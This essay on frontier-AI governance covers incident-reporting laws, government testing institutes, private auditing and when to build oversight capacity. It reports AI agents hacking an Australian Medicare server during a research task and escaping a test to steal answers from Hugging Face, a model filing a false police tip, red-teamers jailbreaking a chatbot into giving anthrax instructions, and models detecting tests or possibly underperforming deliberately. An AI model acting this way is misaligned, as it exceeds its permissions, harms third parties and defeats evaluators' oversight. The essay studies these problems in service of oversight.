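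The date of a training run, the computing power it used and the model's score on a test are facts, much like the calorie count. Whether a model might contribute to a catastrophe is more a matter of judgement, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of that risk. California could reply that each company chooses its own methods and thresholds, and that the law doesn't punish a reasonable statement made in good faith. It could also argue that product safety is very different from political speech. How a court would rule is uncertain. A legislature that wanted to reduce the legal risk would ask mainly for facts, which are also easier for officials to check.

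### What the current laws collect

After BIS abandoned its rule, the main reporting requirements came from the states and the European Union.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to include those above 10²⁵ operations |
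| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

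New York's deadline is the clearest difference between the two state laws, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The same office can also write more detailed rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection, and reduced the fines. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

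Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

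The American incident reports are short. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York requires the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Someone who knew the facts could write such a report in an afternoon, so it is hard to call the requirement a burden. But officials wouldn't learn very much from the report. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how hard it was for a model to escape its test environment, whether the company's monitoring caught it, and what had changed before testing resumed.

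SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't give them permission to pass on the summaries of risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like this confusing, because those summaries are probably the most relevant to national security.

A company can also reduce what it has to report by assessing less. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use but doesn't say how thorough an assessment must be. The duty to follow a published safety framework similarly gives companies a reason to promise less. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to. If the complaint is right, OpenAI would have faced less legal risk had it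 promised less.

The fines may do little to change this. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) puts the maximum under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as a large developer, with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

At a hearing in August 2026, the state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, which should make compliance a little clearer.

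### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

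OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there read the message until the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the breach and the delay utterly unacceptable but said the impact was relatively minor, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Marles also said the system hadn't been compromised "in any way". That is hard to reconcile with the email in which OpenAI said its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had created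 a small test file on it. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" by the same four triggers. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The other applies when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing public suggests the Medicare agent did all of this.

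California has already read the definition narrowly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether this met the definition. A state official told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it the same month.

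It is less clear whether the EU Code applies. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but lawyers could argue about whether this one was serious enough and how far the Code reaches when an internal model breaks into a computer in Australia.

If every law had covered the breach and had already been in force, the reporting deadlines would have run from 12 August at the latest, because OpenAI must have discovered the breach by then.

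| Law | Report due by | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | 17 August | European AI Office |
| SB 53 | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | Services Australia |

The abandoned BIS rule would have been slower. OpenAI's next quarterly notice after 12 August would have been due on 15 October, and its answers to BIS's follow-up questions might not have arrived until November. Those answers would have covered the incident only if BIS had asked about incidents of this kind. Quarterly reports are useful for following a company's plans and test results, but not for dealing with a break-in.

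None of these deadlines would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which had the insecure server. American or European officials could have passed on the news, but a simpler rule would make developers promptly notify anyone whose systems their models break into.

Most of the delay came before a reporting deadline would have started. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A reporting requirement can shorten only the second period. To shorten the first, a government would have to require better monitoring of AI agents. That would regulate how companies operate, which is a larger step than asking them to report what they already know.

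The incident did little damage, so someone who wants fewer rules could say the laws were right to leave it out. But the agent's behaviour matters more than the damage. It hacked a government website to complete an ordinary research task, and officials would want to know how often that happens before an agent does it somewhere more dangerous. They wouldn't need an urgent report of every case. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise their reports, which would work well for incidents like this.

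### The Philadelphia tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

No state law would have required a report, even if all three had been in force, because nobody was hurt and one false tip hardly shows a greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53's reporting requirement might not have applied to the model anyway, since a small model can fall below the law's computing threshold, and the law only encourages reports about models below it. The EU Code probably wouldn't have covered the incident either, because spam in a police inbox isn't serious harm.

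Existing law is an uncertain substitute for reporting. A person who knowingly gives the police false information can face charges, but it is much less clear how the law applies when a model does so and nobody at the company intended it. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have lost time on a murder case or suspected the wrong person.

### What employees can report

An employee may know about an incident that the company has no duty to disclose. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only some of the staff who work on catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a violation of the law.

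For the Medicare breach, this would make an employee's protection depend on a difficult legal question. Australia had to set up a taskforce to find out whether the breach was illegal there. An OpenAI employee who reasonably believed it broke American law could probably have reported it to the authorities safely, but one who only thought Australia ought to know would have been taking a risk.

The EU has a similar gap. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but Winter and Bullock note that it generally doesn't protect those who report a danger that breaks no EU law. Other industries do have this protection. American railway workers, for example, are protected when they report any hazardous safety or security condition, whether or not it is illegal.

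Wider whistleblower protection would put little burden on developers, because they wouldn't have to file anything. Winter and Bullock concede that some former employees might bring frivolous lawsuits. Companies may also worry that an employee will reveal trade secrets, so the law should direct employees' reports to an agency that can keep them secure. But employees can only report what they know, and apparently nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach for weeks.

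## Whether governments can build expertise that is useful

A government that receives reports from AI developers needs staff who can judge those reports. Sceptics doubt that it can hire them. They argue that anyone who understands frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them, so government will end up with the people those companies didn't want. They also expect government testers to measure what is easy to measure, which may have little to do with what goes wrong once millions of people use a model. And they expect the public to assume that a model is safe because officials have examined it, which is the false sense of security that Daniel Lyons warns about.

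Britain and the United States have both had testing institutes since November 2023, long enough to compare these predictions with what happened.

### Three offices

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of AI development surprised even them. Sunak announced what is now AISI that November. It does research for the government and has no power to regulate. AISI lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

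The American office opened inside NIST at about the same time, under the name AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI. The administration has since changed the name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the office's current duties. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compares American models with foreign ones. It is also supposed to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad, so the office that looks for dangers in American models also has to defend the companies that make them. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted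 nuclear power and regulated it. The AI office's conflict is milder because it regulates nobody.

CAISI's 2026 funding is about $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to be bigger. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen.

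The European AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, is different because it enforces a law. It can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and test a model if the documents aren't enough. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but many worked on law, policy or the promotion of European AI. That year it offered about €9 million to outside contractors for help with testing.

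| | CAISI | UK AISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Main job | Testing for national security risks, voluntary standards | Research and testing to inform government | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Funding | About $15 million a year | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | About €46.5 million at the start, according to early reports |
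| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it by law |
| Pay for specialists | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | Roughly €50,000 to €60,000 to start, for contract staff |

### Hiring on a government salary

The New York Times reports that many of the British staff turned down company offers worth several million dollars. Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-founded the institute, had backed Anthropic early and sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion.

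Governments have hired people whom AI companies also wanted. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, once ran OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But hiring a hundred people who will accept much lower pay doesn't prove that government could hire a thousand. Some of the British staff also call their job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they will eventually leave.

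IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's 2025 plan asks of it. About $52 million would pay for the core teams, or roughly 150 people at IFP's assumed cost of $350,000 each, including overheads. Hiring that many doesn't seem impossible, given Britain's experience. A smaller version that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million.

The American office's troubles have had more to do with money and politics than with a shortage of applicants. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the head of NIST was filling in. People hired from AI companies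 may go easy on their old employers or hope to return to them. But nearly everyone with experience of building frontier models got it at one of a handful of companies, so a government that rules those people out will have to train its own experts or do without. Hogarth's solution, selling the shares, seems better than excluding them.

Few people in Washington openly oppose a larger CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also supports more funding in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. As an example of what expertise is for, it argues that a small team of analysts could have foreseen AI's growing demand for electricity years in advance, but the government had not assigned anyone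 to look for such trends.

In June a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some members wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but House rules capped the figure at $20 million, less than the $27 million the administration had requested for 2027.

### Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview

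When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. Six days later, the institute published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The testers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the harder tasks, they ran each model five times and let it use up to 50 million tokens per run (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

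A real intruder has to combine many such skills, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. The testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the entire network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

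The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck among the ordinary computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack a factory or a power station.

The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company networks once it had a way in. They couldn't say how it would do against good defences. They advised organisations to install updates promptly, restrict access and keep proper logs, and said they would build harder simulations with active defenders.

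A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since no model had solved it before, and so is the average of 28.5 steps that the best American models had reached on The Last Ones by July.

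The British test gave people outside Anthropic a second opinion on Mythos Preview from testers who weren't selling it. It didn't change Anthropic's plans, because the company had already decided not to release the model to the public.

### Breaking the safeguards

The institute's red team has more direct influence on the AI systems the public uses. The New York Times watched four of its members try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to generate and send it thousands of questions, and eventually it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The team sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

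According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. This is probably the clearest case of government testing making a widely used model safer. The work cost Britain very little and gave OpenAI free expert testing.

The dozen repairs did not show that GPT-5 was safe. The New York Times reports that the red team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it recently needed only about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A safety certificate issued after the repairs would have meant very little, as Lyons would expect. But the institute doesn't issue certificates, and because it keeps announcing new flaws, it is unlikely to give anyone a false sense of security.

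### What the tests miss

Neil Chilson makes a more basic objection, that laboratory tests of a general-purpose technology are misleading. A tester could study an electric motor for a year without learning whether the buyer will put it in a dialysis machine or a torpedo, and a language model has far more uses than a motor. The Medicare breach and the false tip to the Philadelphia police give his argument some support, since testing whether a model can hack or make anthrax wouldn't have predicted either incident.

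For a few dangerous abilities, however, officials can learn a great deal from laboratory tests. If a model takes over a simulated network, it can probably take over a real one with similarly weak security, whoever is using it. The test doesn't measure how many people will try such an attack, but officials can estimate that separately, as they do with explosives.

A failed test is much weaker evidence. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, and a newer version solved it in May. A model may also fail because the testers didn't give it enough computing power. The institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's later warning that lower-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is. At that limit, ten attempts by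 one model on one simulation can use a billion tokens.

Good testing also takes staff time. IFP explains that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to bring out its full abilities. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. For instance, an agent that looks up the answer online gets credit for a skill it may not have. The June executive order gives American officials at most 30 days with a model. They can run many tests in a month but may not have time to understand the results, especially if several companies release models at once.

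Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can pass and then misbehave in real use. UK AISI studies this problem but hasn't solved it. The problem affects tests of how a model behaves more than tests of what it can do, because a model can't complete a task such as taking over a network unless it has the ability, though it could hide an ability by deliberately doing badly.

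All of these problems make tests better at revealing dangers than at showing that a model is safe. The tests can help a government decide what to worry about, but a government that uses them to declare models safe will eventually be wrong about one.

### Access by invitation

CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Developers have mostly been willing, perhaps because the testers are useful to them. But careless or rushed companies, which officials would most like to test, have the most reason to refuse. The New York Times reports that even the willing companies don't give the British researchers information about how they train their top models.

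The British institute also depends on the US government's goodwill for access to new American models. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute had done nothing wrong and had no power to reverse the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access returned after 17 days.

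An act of Parliament would only partly solve this. Britain could refuse to let a company sell a model there until the institute had tested it, but the company might then sell it in Britain last, or never. Such a law would also have done little to secure access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic wasn't selling to the public anywhere. The European AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, yet the British had access to Mythos Preview in April and the Europeans did not. Skilled testers and a good relationship with the company did more to secure access than legal powers did. That could change if the AI Office uses its new power to fine companies, or if relations between London and Washington get worse.

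### Whether anyone listens

Good tests are wasted if decision-makers ignore them. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's most powerful models days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw them in June 2026, but that its findings seem to have had little influence. Presidential advisers fought among themselves over the decision. The published safety documents for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found.

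Outsiders can't easily judge CAISI's work because it has published little since June, when the administration reportedly ordered it to stop. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised that report with the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics fear the president's staff will alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money.

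The British institute is close to the centre of power. Leung advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, while running its technical work. In November his successor, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter the institute had sent him. The institute wrote that AI's abilities might outgrow people's means of controlling them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027.

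A letter like this is an expert judgement, and nobody can check it the way they could check a score on a hacking test. The institute also keeps a lot of its research private, but it publishes enough for other experts to see how good its testers are. That gives Burnham, and the people who distrust Burnham, some reason to take the letter seriously. CAISI's findings may be just as good, but if nobody outside government can read them, an official who dislikes them can dismiss them much more easily.

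### Leaving it to private auditors

Private testers avoid some of these difficulties. They can pay more, hire faster and continue their work when the government changes. METR already tests models for some of the leading developers, as does Apollo Research, which looks for deception. They also cover dangers that a small public institute may lack the specialists to investigate.

Dean Ball proposed a full system of this kind in a 2025 paper on private governance. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to join a body, and which one. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a body became lax, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

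Under Ball's proposal, several licensed auditors could try different standards at once and replace a bad one without waiting for a legislature. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient auditor. Ball relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, which works only if someone in government can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, and he accepts that his system needs a competent public office. Victims of misuse would also lose a right to sue and rely on the auditor's vigilance instead, so they would have good reason to want more than basic competence from that office.

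Obernolte and Lori Trahan took up a similar idea in a draft bill. According to Transformer, the bill would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license "independent verification organizations" to audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a comparable system for Britain, in which UK AISI would help set requirements for testing firms and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them. Under both plans, private auditing would add to the public institute's work.

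The usual weakness of private auditing is that auditors depend on their clients for money, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason not to upset the client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because it leaves out the British institute. The federation proposes that an independent organisation accredit evaluators and handle their funding.

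A different sort of conflict can arise when government relies on private firms to design its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published a test of the risk that models pose in chemistry, which it produced in partnership with CAISI to help government agencies. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought nearly half the company in 2025. The test may be excellent, but CAISI needs its own chemists, or some borrowed from another agency, to judge its quality.

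Auditors can fail badly when nobody inspects their work, as happened in corporate accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. That board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, more than 25 times CAISI's, but it oversees the audits of thousands of companies. An AI equivalent would cover perhaps a dozen developers, so it could be far smaller. It could, for example, rerun a sample of each auditor's tests and investigate any large differences. But its staff would need to be about as skilled as the auditors, and the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool.

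### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, which produced around 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to computer security. By the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and cost $22 million a year. That is more than $45 million in today's money, about three times what CAISI gets.

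Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, won both houses in 1994 and closed the Office of Technology Assessment in September 1995. Critics said that its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and that other bodies could do the same work. Some Republicans also still resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan.

The effects of closing the office are hard to measure. Its admirers credit it with savings far larger than its budget, including several hundred million dollars from a study of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers, but such estimates assume Congress would otherwise have wasted the money. It is also hard to tell which later laws would have been better if the office had stayed open. House committees lost about a third of their staff in the same year, so Congress lost expertise in several ways at once. The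 National Academies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) continued to advise Congress, though they worked differently and seldom produced the same kind of long study of policy options.

Replacing the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, took 24 years. GAO began a few technology assessments in 2002 but didn't set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019. Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could have reopened the office in any of those years by funding it. Several members proposed this, but Congress never did it.

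## Whether preparation can wait until the risks are clear

Congress took 24 years to replace its technology office. That delay is a good reason to keep an office that already works, but it doesn't show that a government should open one now. Someone could agree that expertise on frontier AI is useful and still prefer to wait until the dangers are clearer, when officials would know which experts to hire and what to ask developers.

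### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge explained the trouble with waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was lead in petrol. Carmakers had designed engines around leaded fuel and oil companies had built refineries to produce it, so removing the lead meant changing both.

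Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and two colleagues made it the subject of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argued that legislators write laws for the technology of the day, and that legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower. In 1986, for example, Congress let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when hardly anyone stored email that long. Free storage soon changed that, but the rule was still law thirty years later.

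Passing laws faster would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because a government still wouldn't know which laws to pass, and even one that knew exactly what to do could be too late. Thierer has treated the pacing problem as a reason to rely less on formal rules. Winter and Bullock instead conclude from it that governments should prepare early, partly because people are bad at recognising exponential growth. They point out that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

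### A rule for deciding

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value waiting before a decision that can't be undone, such as building a dam that floods a canyon. Suppose the dam is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, and people will learn which next year. Building it today is worth nothing on average. Waiting a year lets them build only if the dam would bring a gain, which is worth 5 on average, and this extra 5 is called the option value.

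This reasoning favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. An opponent of early preparation could say that a government can always create an agency later, but may never be able to close one. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment is a counterexample, but that office regulated nobody, so it had few powerful defenders. An agency that enforces rules would probably be harder to close.

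Option value alone doesn't say how much preparation is worth. A simple rule is to prepare early if

p × (Lu − Lp) > c + e

where

- p is the chance that government must act before it could build capacity from nothing
- Lu is the loss if it acts unprepared
- Lp is the loss if it acts prepared
- c is the cost of preparing
- e is the expected harm from officials misusing the capacity.

The expected loss is p × Lu without preparation and p × Lp + c + e with it. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller total.

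The chance p is lower than the chance of an emergency, because a government that needs one year to hire experts and gets two years' warning loses little by waiting. So p is the chance that government will have to act multiplied by the chance that the warning will be too short. If these are 25% and 20%, p is 5%.

Suppose p is 5%, a prepared government would lose $100 billion less in an emergency, and preparing costs $1 billion. The expected saving is $5 billion, so preparing is worthwhile if e is below $4 billion. These numbers are illustrative, though $1 billion would pay for IFP's full version of CAISI for about twelve years. The table shows how large e can be before preparing stops being worthwhile, if c stays at $1 billion.

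| Saving in an emergency (Lu − Lp) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Never worthwhile | $0 | $3 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $4 billion | $19 billion |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | $49 billion | $199 billion |

Misused capacity could cost $4 billion fairly easily. If AI eventually adds 1% to American GDP, which is near the bottom of the forecasts, it will add roughly $300 billion a year, and needlessly delaying all of that by a month would cost about $25 billion. Preparing would stop being worthwhile if it made such a delay 16 percentage points more likely, since the expected cost would then be $4 billion. But a testing office can't delay the whole industry on its own. Someone would also have to give it, or another agency, the power to do so.

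So e depends heavily on what the government is preparing. Winter and Bullock think that skill at testing models is unlikely to threaten citizens, whereas emergency powers easily could. As a safeguard, they suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. And e should include only the harm that preparation adds. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used powers it already had, so a smaller CAISI wouldn't have protected the company.

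### When 95% of the money is probably wasted

Winter and Bullock claim that spending on a measure could be justified "a thousand times over in expectation" even if it were 95% likely to be wasted. For $1 billion of spending, the measure would have to bring $20 trillion of benefit, about two-thirds of America's annual GDP, in the 5% of cases where it worked. To recover the $1 billion in expectation, it would have to bring only $20 billion in those cases.

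The weaker claim, that a government should sometimes pay for projects that are unlikely to succeed, is therefore easy to defend. The stronger claim is too vague, because Winter and Bullock ask for a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history, and that impact could be small. For example, a report that helps officials act a day sooner might be worth very little.

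A more general objection is that very large stakes can justify almost anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks for his victim's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

Five per cent is far higher than the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. Still, a government shouldn't accept the figure without evidence, because when trillions are at stake, almost any probability will seem to justify the spending.

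Winter and Bullock raise a similar objection to some scholars' argument that governments should restrict AI because even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the benefits could be just as large. The same reply applies to their own calculation. If good officials could make the arrival of transformative AI trillions of dollars more valuable, bad officials could do damage on the same scale. A 5% chance of gaining $20 trillion is worth nothing on average if it comes with a 5% chance of losing $20 trillion.

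"Almost unlimited" spending, which Winter and Bullock also recommend, doesn't follow either. The rule compares preparing with doing nothing, while a finance minister has to compare preparing with other uses of the money, such as vaccines and flood defences. Each extra dollar also tends to achieve less than the last. The first $84 million a year would let CAISI do its existing work, but the tenth billion might mostly raise the pay of the same few hundred experts.

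### How long it takes to get ready

Whether p is closer to 1% or 20% depends partly on how quickly a government can build capacity. Winter and Bullock say this takes years. They don't give figures, but there are figures for some recent examples.

| What officials obtained | Start and finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | US AI Safety Institute announced in November 2023, agreements signed in August 2024 | 9 months |
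| A published test of a model before release | Same institute, working with Britain's, by November 2024 | 12 months |
| A reporting law in California | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, SB 53 took effect in January 2026 | 15 months |
| Power to fine developers of general-purpose models | European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the power began in August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |

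A small team can apparently do something useful in about a year if developers cooperate. Ordinary American hiring uses up much of that time, since filling a federal job takes around 100 days on average and a top secret clearance can easily take another six months. In an emergency, the government could move faster by borrowing people from its intelligence agencies or from companies. Building a large staff or a legal system takes longer than setting up a small team.

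AI can change a great deal in a year. METR measures a model by the longest software task it can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a human would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. It then rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low.

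Her figure of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, METR staff found that publicly available models were quickly improving at skills useful for AI research, and that this improvement was becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

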